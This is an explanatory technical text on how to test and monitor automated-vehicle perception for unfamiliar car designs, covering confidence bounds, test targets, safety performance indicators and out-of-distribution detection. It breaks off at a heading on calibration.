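Suppose a test fleet goes through $n$ encounters without a single miss. The true miss rate $p$ may still be above zero, because a system with a small miss rate can get through a test by luck. If the encounters are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which such luck has a probability of only 5 per cent:

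$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a perception system misses nothing in *n* independent encounters, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. By this rule, 300 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1 in 100, and it takes 300,000 to support one below 1 in 100,000. The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would have no misses.

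The $3/n$ bound also requires the encounters to be independent, and real ones often aren't. When a test car passes the same parked cars every morning, each pass adds little new information, so $n$ should be smaller than the raw count, which makes the bound weaker.

### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

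Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many failures a tester must observe to measure the failure rate itself, since a real fleet will have some. This takes about $(1.96/\delta)^2$ failures to estimate the rate to within a fraction $\delta$ at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent therefore takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths before release. Less severe outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. A run of 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

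The time needed to drive these distances depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list about system safety, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 vehicles. If 100,000 vehicles each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tesla has collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, which already exceeds that distance. It puts Waymo's autonomous driving at more than 100 million miles, a little over a third of the distance in the zero-deaths calculation.

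However, both companies gathered most of these miles after release. A human also supervised Tesla's cars and could prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

The RAND formulas also use the same failure rate for every mile. Kalra and Paddock noted that the human benchmark changes over time; in 1994, American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The automated vehicle's failure rate can change too, because the traffic around it changes, so a mile driven in 2026 is weaker evidence about the rate in 2031 than about the rate in 2026.

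### Two gaps in a year of testing

In the invented example, the manufacturer runs 100 test cars for a year before release, and each encounters 200 other cars a day, for a total of 7.3 million encounters. At the miss rate for familiar cars, 1 in 100,000, the testers should record about 73 misses, enough to measure that rate to within about 23 per cent. None of the encounters involves the new design, because it isn't on sale yet.

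If the test cars could drive on the roads of five years later, when the design makes up 0.1 per cent of encounters, only 7,300 of the 7.3 million encounters would involve it. If the system missed none of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its miss rate of about 1 in 2,400, which is still 41 times the rate for familiar cars. At the assumed miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the testers would expect about seven misses and would almost certainly notice the problem. At 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the rate for familiar cars, they would still have a 23 per cent chance of seeing no misses.

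If a type of road user makes up a share $q$ of encounters, the bound after a test with no failures is $3/(qn)$. The table shows this bound for the 7.3 million encounters.

| Share of encounters | Encounters in the test year | Upper bound if the system misses none | Time for the fleet to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73,000 | 1 in 24,000 | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 7,300 | 1 in 2,400 | 41 years |
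| 0.01% | 730 | 1 in 240 | 410 years |
| 0 | 0 | No bound | Never |

The first three rows concern things that exist but are rare, so the test data undersample them. Abrecht and colleagues call this insufficient coverage and treat it as a separate safety concern from distribution shift over time, which produces the last row. Engineers can close a coverage gap by collecting more examples of the rare cases, for instance by hiring a tow truck for a week or recording beside a bus depot, and then giving those cases more weight in training. The articulated bus that the Cruise car hit and the backwards-towed pickup in Phoenix were both rare cases of this kind, since a test team could have staged either scene before release.

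No amount of driving or staged testing with existing vehicles can close the gap in the last row. A new design leaves that row when it launches, but it is then near the bottom of the table, where a test fleet of ordinary size can establish very little. Engineers therefore need a substitute for the missing cars.

### Splitting the data by date

A company with ten years of recordings can substitute past data for future data by simulating a release several years ago. Engineers choose a cutoff, such as the end of 2022, and train the detector only on recordings from before it. They then measure the miss rate separately on recordings from 2023, 2024 and 2025 to see how quickly performance falls as the training data age. Repeating this with other cutoffs shows whether the decline was steady or came from one unusual year.

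The most useful number is the miss rate on car designs launched after the cutoff. Each design will have few encounters, so it makes sense to pool them first. Suppose the recordings contain 7.3 million encounters, and ten new designs account for 0.1 per cent each. If nine of the designs have the familiar miss rate and the tenth has a rate of 1 in 1,000, the engineers will find about eight misses in 73,000 encounters. They would expect fewer than one if all ten had the familiar rate. The engineers can detect the problem from the pooled rate, then break the misses down by design to find which car is responsible.

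Several things can spoil such a test. If the company changed its cameras in 2024, the result mixes the effect of new cars with that of new cameras. The pretraining data also need a cutoff, because internet photographs from 2025 may include the cars that are supposed to be new to the model. The later years also stop being a fair test once engineers adjust the detector to do better on them. Abrecht and colleagues describe this form of leakage for held-out test sets in general, where repeated evaluation gives developers information about the test data.

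Even a good test result shows only how the system would have handled past changes. A manufacturer that tested on data from 2015 to 2020, for example, would have learned a lot about new SUVs but possibly nothing about delivery robots.

### Simulated cars and cars before launch

Engineers can also create the missing encounters by pasting an image of a new shape into real recordings or rendering a whole scene in a simulator. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the dataset Adver-City, whose creators used the open-source simulator CARLA to rebuild dangerous road layouts from accident reports and add glare and heavy fog. They also point to generative world models, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, which learn from video how scenes develop and can produce new scenes.

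Simulation can quickly produce the 300,000 encounters with a new design that a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires. But the rule of three then bounds the miss rate only in simulation, and engineers still have to show that the detector reacts to a rendered car as it would to a real one. One way to check is to render familiar cars as well. If the detector misses these much more often than real familiar cars, the rendering itself is causing misses, and only the difference in miss rate between the new and familiar rendered cars is informative.

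In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested five general-purpose detectors on simulated stop signs in varying weather, then compared the results qualitatively with recordings from a real test vehicle. They sensibly counted a detection as "in time" only if the car could still stop before the sign. At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet asphalt, so a detection at 40 metres is early enough on a dry road and too late on a wet one. The same criterion would work for a simulated car at the end of a queue.

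A manufacturer can test on its own future models without simulating them, because it has prototypes long before launch and can park them in front of its test vehicles. It lacks this access to competitors' cars, such as the one in the running example, so manufacturers would need some way to lend each other cars or share digital models before launch.

If each approach to a single physical car on a test track takes three minutes, the 3,000 clean approaches needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 take 150 hours, or about a month of working days. The 300,000 approaches needed for 1 in 100,000 would take more than seven years at that pace. The background and road surface would hardly vary, so the approaches would be far from independent. Track tests can find a severe weakness in detecting a new design, but they can't show that the system handles it as well as a familiar car.

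### The soft car and its limits

Organisations that rate new cars for buyers test automatic emergency braking against dummy vehicles. An early dummy was a balloon car. According to *Development of a Test Target for AEB Systems* (2013), its designers first wanted a target that nearly every braking system could detect, so that consumers could see what the new technology did. In a second phase, they planned to make it more realistic and so harder to detect.

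The current standard is the Global Vehicle Target, a foam car under printed vinyl skins that breaks apart on impact. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, agreed on the idea with its American counterparts. Its *Global Vehicle Target Specification* (2018) describes a white hatchback 4.02 metres long, 1.71 wide and 1.43 high, and limits how strongly its surfaces reflect radar and infrared light. *Soft Car 360*, from the supplier AB Dynamics, identifies the standard body as a Ford Fiesta, a small hatchback that went out of production in 2023. The target is almost 80 centimetres shorter than the average car in Waymo's American recordings.

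The Soft Car 360 also comes as a sedan and a very small car, but only the hatchback meets the Euro NCAP and ISO requirements, according to AB Dynamics' *Soft Car 360 Product Specification* (2024). The company makes custom bodies on request, so a soft replica of a new design could be made.

A single target lets buyers compare results, since every manufacturer faces the same test. But braking for a white Fiesta in good light does not show that a system will brake for other vehicles or in other conditions. The test also covered few of the situations in which crashes happen. From 2013 to 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, tested braking at 20 and 40 kilometres per hour towards a stationary car target. IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) puts these scenarios at less than 3 per cent of the police-reported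 rear-end crashes that automatic braking might affect.

The new IIHS test uses speeds of 50, 60 and 70 kilometres per hour and three targets: the soft car, a soft motorcycle and a real semitrailer 16 metres long. With the trailer, the vehicle only has to warn the driver. IIHS estimates that the higher speeds and additional vehicle types make physical tests relevant to 36 per cent of police-reported rear-end crashes and 43 per cent of fatal ones. Testers still drive on dry asphalt in daylight, with no other vehicles nearby, and they make three valid runs for each combination of speed and position. Three runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent (the exact bound, $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, since $n$ is too small for the approximation). The test ranks car models well enough, but it has too few runs to estimate a miss rate.

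Manufacturers respond to new targets. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* still described collisions with motorcycles as a challenge for some systems. By the time of its 2026 awards, IIHS had given a good or acceptable rating to more than 77 per cent of the 2026 models it had tested.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025), which applies from January 2026, uses soft targets representing cars, motorcyclists, cyclists, and adult and child pedestrians. It also introduces points for "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard test. Laboratories check some of these on the track, such as a small change in the target's speed or heading.

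Two of Euro NCAP's layers come close to addressing distribution shift. One covers a different type of road user, such as a truck in place of a car or a standing electric scooter in place of a bicycle. The other covers the same type with a different colour, accessories or shape. Euro NCAP runs no track tests for either and relies on the manufacturer's field data. This is reasonable, because no laboratory could store a foam copy of every car model. But field data collected before the rating can only include designs that were already on the road.

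### The case that new cars are not a problem

A new car model still has wheels, windows, lamps and a number plate, and it appears in lanes where the system expects cars. A detector trained on millions of cars of every make has probably learned what they share, and one more body shape lies well within the variety it already handles. On this view, the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in the running example is far too high.

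A vehicle with lidar can brake for a solid object in its lane without recognising what it is, which makes a lidar obstacle detector a powerful backup for a camera detector. Suppose the camera detector missed the new design in 1 encounter out of 1,000, and the lidar detector missed 1 object in 100, independently of the camera. Both would then miss the new car in 1 encounter out of 100,000, the same rate as for familiar cars in the example.

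Large pretrained models strengthen the case because they learn from image collections far more varied than any company's road recordings. They may have processed images of thousands of unusual vehicles before anyone trains them on traffic.

In IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), researchers drove five 2021 and 2022 model-year cars towards 19 vehicles and dummies at up to 44 miles per hour. The cars warned the driver in about 9 out of 10 trials with the standard car target. Results were statistically equivalent for most of the other targets, including a BMW X5, a Ford F-250 pickup and a Nissan Altima sedan, although these differ greatly in size and shape.

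Crash records are consistent with the track results. IIHS analysed more than 160,000 crashes and found that vehicles with front crash prevention had 53 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles than those without it. The systems were preventing crashes with many kinds of cars at a time when the IIHS rating used one car target at low speed. The transfer experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with them too, since their detectors found most foreign cars and mainly got the size of the boxes wrong.

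This is good evidence that most new cars will not cause serious problems, but weaker evidence about the few that might. The X5, F-250 and Altima are long-established models that the developers' recordings very probably contained. In the crash records, the equipped cars were from model years 2016 to 2020 and most other cars on the road were older, so few of the cars they struck can have been unfamiliar designs. A test in which the standard target fails to trigger a warning 1 time in 10 cannot distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

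The same IIHS study also found limits to generalisation, even for types of vehicle that were already on the road. The cars warned in fewer than 8 out of 10 trials with a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of trailer, and in about 7 out of 10 with motorcycle dummies.

The argument from lidar applies only to vehicles that have it, and many cars with automatic braking rely on a camera and radar. It also depends on the two detectors failing independently, but heavy rain or a dark, low vehicle at night can make both less reliable at once. The example's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is for the whole system, so it describes a vehicle that has no such backup or one whose sensors fail together. An obstacle detector locates an object but gives little help in predicting where it will go, and prediction is what failed with the bus and the pickup.

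There is almost no published evidence on how pretrained models handle new car designs. Vassilev and colleagues assume, but did not measure, that AI models are far less capable than human drivers of handling unfamiliar conditions. Their five detectors had all been trained on the same general photo collection and still lost confidence in fog and under a low sun. These were modest-sized models detecting stop signs, so the result does not show how the largest models would handle an unfamiliar car.

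The disagreement is therefore about the worst designs, because nearly everyone can accept that the typical new car is easy to recognize. A date-split test with results broken down by design would do much to settle it, and the companies that have the recordings could run one now.

### Writing the assumptions down

A manufacturer's release decision depends on what it believes about future cars. The practical step is to write that belief down as an assumption, with the evidence for it, the name of the person responsible for it, and a date on which that person must check it again. Abrecht and colleagues ask for something similar when they call for an argument that the unknowns add little enough to the remaining risk. For the running example, part of the list of assumptions might look like this.

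| Assumption | Evidence at release | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses no new car design more than ten times as often as familiar cars | Date-split test on three later years | Head of perception testing | Every three months, against the list of announced launches |
| Radar or lidar detects car-sized objects that the camera misses | Track tests with dark and low targets, at night and in rain | Head of sensors | Every year, and after any change of supplier |
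| No new kind of vehicle uses the roads in the ODD | Local traffic rules and sales figures | ODD manager | Every month, for each city |
| The detector treats rendered cars like real ones | Paired test on familiar cars | Head of simulation | After every change to the simulator |

An assumption is useful only if someone could find it to be false, which rules out "the system generalises well" but allows "no more than ten times as often". The new design in the example would exceed that limit by a factor of ten. The owner should be one person, because a department can easily miss a date.

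The review dates matter most just after a launch, when there are too few misses to raise an alarm. The new design sells 60,000 cars in its first year, so it accounts for an average of about 0.01 per cent of encounters over that year. If the manufacturer kept its 100 test cars on the road throughout, they would encounter the design about 750 times and would probably miss it once or not at all. Someone checking the list of announced launches would know about the car before the first one was sold.

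## Choosing what to measure after release

On each review date, the owner of a release assumption needs a measurement that would change if the assumption had failed. A fleet of connected vehicles can supply thousands of measurements, but most have little to do with safety. It makes sense to start from what the manufacturer claimed at release and work towards the data, because a team that starts from the data tends to monitor whatever is easy to log. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes earlier work that derives monitoring requirements in this direction.

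### One row of a monitoring plan

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers break its main claim into smaller ones until they can test each one. Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into claims that it detects them, steers around them, and stops if it can't steer around them.

In the running example, the relevant claim is that the system detects vehicles ahead early enough, whatever their make. This claim depends on the first assumption in the release list.

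| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system detects vehicles ahead in time, whatever their make |
| Assumption | It misses no new design more than ten times as often as familiar cars |
| Quantity | Miss rate for each design launched since the training data ended |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Time window | Three months, starting at the launch |
| Person who must act | Head of perception testing, who opens an investigation within two working days |

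As in the stop-sign tests, a detection is "in time" if the vehicle can still stop. A vehicle that travels at speed $v$, reacts after a time $t_r$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 110 kilometres per hour, with half a second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared (about the hardest a car can manage on a dry road), this is 74 metres. If the system first detects a stationary car at 60 metres, the encounter counts as a miss.

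The threshold is ten times the familiar miss rate of 1 in 100,000. Willers and colleagues concede that in many cases nobody can derive such a limit analytically, and the factor of ten is also a judgement. The manufacturer should set the threshold before the data arrive, when nobody has a reason to change it.

The window has to be long enough that a record without misses would show that the miss rate meets the threshold. Suppose 100,000 customers' cars have the system and each encounters 200 other cars a day, as the test cars did. In the first three months after the launch, an average of 7,500 cars of the new design are on the road, and the fleet encounters them about 47,000 times. If it missed none, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 1 in 15,000, which meets the threshold. The first two months would bring only 21,000 encounters, which is too few to show this even if the fleet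 missed none.

At the example's miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the fleet would miss the new design about 47 times in those three months, and the threshold allows about five. These counts assume that the manufacturer recognises every miss, but in practice it has to estimate the rate from a small number of checked recordings.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. For example, a dedicated team works around the clock to examine every *minimal risk manoeuvre* in the fleet, in which a vehicle brings itself to a stable stop because it cannot safely continue. The team uses preset criteria for shutting the system down in an area where such stops cluster.

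### Safety performance indicators

The row above describes a *safety performance indicator* (SPI), a measured quantity with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and someone has to fix the safety case or the system. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, but manufacturers of driver assistance can use the same method.

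A key performance indicator, such as fuel economy, measures general product quality and may have no connection to safety. A camera's false negative rate of 1 per cent is also not a safety performance indicator (SPI) by itself, because whether that rate is good enough depends on the other sensors.

Koopman's blog post *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes SPIs that measure outcomes, such as collisions and near misses. Others measure whether faults occur more often than the safety case assumes, how often the system encounters surprises, and how often its fallbacks are needed and work. Koopman gives the example of a vehicle with two redundant computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes. The vehicle drives normally, so nobody on board notices. But if the safety calculation assumed one computer crash a year, both computers will probably fail together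 much sooner than calculated.

Redundant sensors can hide a weakness in the same way. Werling and colleagues consider three sensors that trigger braking when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

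$$p = p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1p_3(1-p_2) + p_2p_3(1-p_1) + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

where the last term covers a miss by all three sensors.

Testing the complete system to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters, so the independence assumption reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. Engineers can also check the assumption after release. If it holds, they should find about eleven encounters in a million in which two sensors missed the same pedestrian, whereas finding 200 would mean it is wrong.

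An SPI can also raise confidence in a claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to calculate this, and they test it on a detector of traffic cones in a simulator. Their SPI is the share of cones within a set distance that the detector misses in each frame. If $r$ observations support a claim and $s$ contradict it, they divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

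$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty below 0.001. For a new car design the fleet has never encountered, $r$ and $s$ are both zero and the uncertainty is 1, no matter how much evidence there is about other cars. This is a good reason to keep a separate record for each design.

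Herd and Heinemann's method increases confidence slowly after release while the safety performance indicator (SPI) stays within its threshold, and cuts it immediately after a violation. They deliberately give up the exactness of standard Bayesian updating for a faster response. Their simulator provides the true position of every cone, information that is not available to a car on the road.

The indicators themselves also need checking. Ratiu and colleagues, at Volkswagen and its software subsidiary CARIAD, propose "meta-SPIs" for this in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). For example, a manufacturer could count crashes that were not preceded by a rise in late detections. If there are many, late detections are a poor early warning. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links each indicator to the relevant claims, assumptions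 and evidence, so that engineers can trace which of them a violation affects.

### Leading and lagging measures

A *lagging* measure counts past harm, and a *leading* measure counts events that tend to come before harm. Crashes are the outcome that matters, but they accumulate slowly. In the first year after its launch, the new design makes up about 0.01 per cent of encounters, so the fleet of 100,000 cars encounters it 730,000 times and misses it 730 times. If one miss in 1,000 ends in a crash, because the driver or another system usually intervenes, the manufacturer should expect fewer than one crash with the new design that year, compared with about 73 with familiar cars.

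The timings in this table are rough judgements for a fleet of that size.

| Measure | What it reveals | How soon | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | Actual harm, whatever the cause | Years for one car design | Too few to compare designs |
| Late detections | Weak perception of particular objects | Weeks to months | Leaves out cars that the system never detected |
| Flickering tracks | Objects that the detector finds difficult | Days to weeks | Glare and partly hidden cars also cause flicker |
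| Hard braking | Late reactions, including wrong predictions | Weeks | Other drivers cause much of it, and a system that misses a car may not brake at all |
| Driver takeovers | Situations that drivers thought unsafe | Weeks | Some drivers take over for comfort, and inattentive drivers do not take over |
| Disagreement between sensors | Misses by one sensor that another detects | Days | A false alarm looks like a miss by the other sensor |

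A *track* is the record of one object over successive frames, and it flickers when the perception system keeps losing the object or changing its class. Tracking software can bridge short gaps, which makes the vehicle safer but hides the weakness in detection. Koopman therefore recommends recording how often the software bridges gaps and for how long. Random gaps may be harmless, but gaps that cluster on one type of object point to a systematic problem.

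Surprises can also reveal a change on the road. Koopman gives the example of a "pedestrian" who accelerates from standing to 20 miles per hour. A single case may be a sprinter, but frequent cases probably mean that rental scooters are now in use in the area. Engineers have to sort surprises by cause, because one caused by an ordinary software bug is not evidence of a change in the outside world.

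Driver takeovers are probably the easiest measure to misuse. Companies testing automated vehicles in California have reported *disengagements*, in which the system or a test driver ended automated driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites two analyses of how poorly these data support comparisons. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its own system is safer. A manufacturer has the same problem when it compares its own fleet before and after changing its instructions to drivers.

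The link between leading measures and harm is also partly unproven. Traffic Technology Today notes that researchers lack the data to show which leading measures predict crashes for automated vehicles, and that some may work differently than they do for human drivers. For example, people often brake hard after a lapse in attention, while a computer may brake hard because it reacts quickly. Manufacturers should therefore keep counting crashes, even though they cannot wait for crashes before acting.

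### Weighting a miss by its danger

Average precision, the usual score for comparing detectors, is a poor indicator of safety. It summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, but a vehicle uses the ones its engineers chose. It also barely reflects failures on rare objects. If a new car design made up 0.1 per cent of cars and the system missed every one, average precision for cars would fall by only about 0.1 points out of 100.

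The score also gives every labelled object the same weight. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour that misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss counts as much as one directly in front of the car, although the pedestrian is a minute's drive away. Harmless distant misses may therefore make a detector look worse than it is, and an update may raise the score by finding more distant cars while missing more nearby ones.

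Distance alone is also a crude weight. If the equipped vehicle is travelling at 110 kilometres per hour, a stationary car 60 metres ahead is two seconds away, but a car at that distance moving at the same speed poses no immediate danger. *Time to collision*, the distance divided by the closing speed, accounts for this difference. Yan points out that it assumes both vehicles will keep their current speeds. Two cars driving five metres apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, although they could collide if the one in front braked.

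The duration of a miss matters because the vehicle keeps moving. For a stationary car, distance, speed and duration can be combined into the speed at which the vehicle would hit it:

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(D - v\,t_r)},$$

where $D$ is the distance at the first detection. If the value under the root is negative, the vehicle stops in time. The formula applies as long as $D$ is greater than the distance covered during the reaction time. The table uses the same speed, reaction time and braking as before.

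| Stationary car comes into view at | Detector misses it for | First detection at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 2 seconds | 189 m | Stops with 115 m to spare |
| 120 m | 1 second | 89 m | Stops with 16 m to spare |
| 120 m | 2 seconds | 59 m | Hits it at 55 km/h |
| 80 m | 0.5 seconds | 65 m | Hits it at 43 km/h |

If an analyst only counted missed frames, the first and third rows would look equally bad, and the harmless first row would look four times as bad as the last. The analyst could instead weight each miss by the square of the impact speed, because the energy of a crash grows with that square. But the weights depend on the assumed braking. If a wet road halves the braking, the vehicle needs 132 metres to stop, and even the case in the second row ends in a crash. It is therefore sensible to report the unweighted count as well.

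### Choosing slices

A *slice* is a subset of the data with a shared property, such as all encounters with one car model. The plan needs slices because the overall miss rate in the example rises by only a tenth in five years, too little to trigger any reasonable alarm. Good slices are defined by properties that could plausibly affect detection and that engineers could act on, such as car design, distance, darkness and city. Abrecht and colleagues also recommend slices for groups of people who are rare in the data, and note that wheelchair users are much less common than walking pedestrians.

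The most useful way to identify unfamiliar cars is by whether their design was on sale when the engineers collected the training data. A manufacturer may not know this for every car its fleet encounters, so it needs a substitute. American records typically give a car's model year, and European registration documents give the date of first registration, but both are imperfect. A car first registered in 2027 may have a design from 2019, so a group of recently registered cars mixes familiar and unfamiliar designs, which dilutes the effect of unfamiliarity. A ten-year-old import can be unfamiliar if nobody sold that model where the engineers recorded their data.

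Software that recognises car models from images can assign each encounter to a design directly, but it is also subject to distribution shift. It has no label for models launched after it was trained, and may mistake them for similar older ones. The plan should therefore include a slice for cars that the software cannot identify with confidence, and analysts should check that slice first.

Engineers can use the equipped vehicle's registration date to tell sensor wear apart from a problem with new designs.

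More slices also mean more false alarms. With 300 car designs and a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm for each, the head of perception testing would face about 15 false alarms every three months. One remedy is to pool the new designs first, as in the date-split test. Another is to require a second window to confirm the result, but this leaves a real problem on the road for another three months.

### Driving models without an object list

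All these measurements of perception need a list of detected objects. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several families of *end-to-end* driving systems, in which learned models turn sensor data into a driving plan. Some still produce intermediate outputs such as objects and maps. Others have no explicit perception step, so engineers have no list to check for missing cars. A third family builds on models that process both images and language, and some of these models write out their reasoning before they plan.

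A separate detector could run on the same recordings and supply the missing list, but it can only show what was visible. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether six driving models react to a hazard in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real recordings, at the point the vehicle would reach between half a second and two seconds later. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes came from the object.

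An off-the-shelf detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the edited front-camera images, but the driving models mostly failed to plan safely around them. In the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62 per cent of the plans were still unsafe. When a crossing pedestrian was inserted, more than a third of the plans from another model, AutoVLA, shifted by less than five centimetres on average. Theodoridis and colleagues found that excluding cases in which even the hardest braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the measured improvement in safety.

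The 99.3 per cent figure is for the separate detector, so it does not prove that the driving models recognised the hazards. The two Alpamayo models provide better evidence because they reason in words. When a pedestrian was inserted, their text usually mentioned the person and called for slowing or stopping, but most of their plans did not include enough braking. An engineer who monitored only the text would have recorded a correct detection. When a car was inserted, recognition was also a problem. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases and the newer Alpamayo 2 in 24 per cent, which is worrying for a vehicle approaching a queue.

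Standard scores did not reveal the weakness either. Over three stages of training, the model ReCogDrive improved from 84.1 to 90.8 on a general driving benchmark. At speeds below 20 kilometres per hour, seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead raised its share of safe plans by 10 percentage points after the first stage, but by only 3 after the last.

Theodoridis and colleagues then briefly trained part of ReCogDrive on edited scenes where the correct plan was to brake. The gain in safe plans, averaged over all hazards and distances, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the benchmark score fell by only 0.2. The model also braked more for animals, which were absent from the new training data. This suggests the model could already recognise a blocked path but had rarely learned to brake for one.

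In the test, each model produced a single four-second plan and could not correct it a moment later, as a moving vehicle could. Speeds were at most 40 kilometres per hour, and the inserted objects were not fully photorealistic. The results therefore do not give a crash rate, but they show that a high detection score is weak evidence of safe driving.

For an end-to-end system, the claim in the monitoring plan should therefore be that the vehicle slows in time for vehicles ahead. Engineers can measure this without knowing what the model detected. They find when the planned trajectory first slows for a stationary car and calculate the deceleration needed to stop, $v^2/(2s)$, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $s$ is the remaining distance. At 110 kilometres per hour, a vehicle that starts to slow at 150 metres needs a moderate 3.1 metres per second squared, and one that starts at 60 metres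 needs 7.8, close to the limit on a dry road. The manufacturer can compare this figure across car designs on the road and, before a launch, across cars rendered into old recordings.

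## Spotting unfamiliar objects while the vehicle is driving

Engineers examine the recordings from a monitoring plan days or weeks after the drive, but the vehicle has to judge within a fraction of a second, and without labels, whether its perception is reliable. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* methods flag an input as unlike the training data. The vehicle can respond immediately, for example by slowing down, or it can store the scene and send it to the manufacturer. A flag that is too unreliable to trigger braking may still be good enough for choosing recordings.

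The new design in the running example is hard to flag because it is still a car. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the similar example of a classifier that has learned cats and dogs from only a few breeds. Other breeds are out of distribution (OOD) for this classifier, even though they are also cats and dogs. In the textbook's terms, inputs close to the training data are *near* OOD and very different ones are *far* OOD. A sofa on the motorway is far OOD and fairly easy to flag, while a new hatchback is near OOD and easy to confuse with familiar cars.

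### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar inputs

The cheapest candidate for a flag is the detector's own confidence score. For each object, the last layer of the network computes one number per class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest $p_k$ serves as the confidence, and it needs almost no extra computation because the detector already calculates it. But a low score is an unreliable sign that an object is unfamiliar, because networks can give high scores to kinds of objects they were never trained on.

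Networks can be overconfident about unfamiliar objects partly because many use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values alone. Far from the training data, their logits change linearly, so the gap between them can keep growing. Logits of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, while logits of 20 and 10 give 0.99995. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that these networks can produce arbitrarily high probabilities far from the training data.

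Training adds a second cause, which also affects inputs close to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier only learns features that separate its own classes. A classifier trained to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck because the dog shares some feature with trucks. The softmax has to divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes, however badly they all fit.

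Li and colleagues measured the effect on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. They set each threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed. Familiar images that could reasonably carry several labels got low confidence, and a familiar car half-hidden behind a van may set off a confidence alarm for the same reason. The classifiers were labelling whole photographs, so the 60 per cent is not an estimate for a car's detector.

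### Calibration

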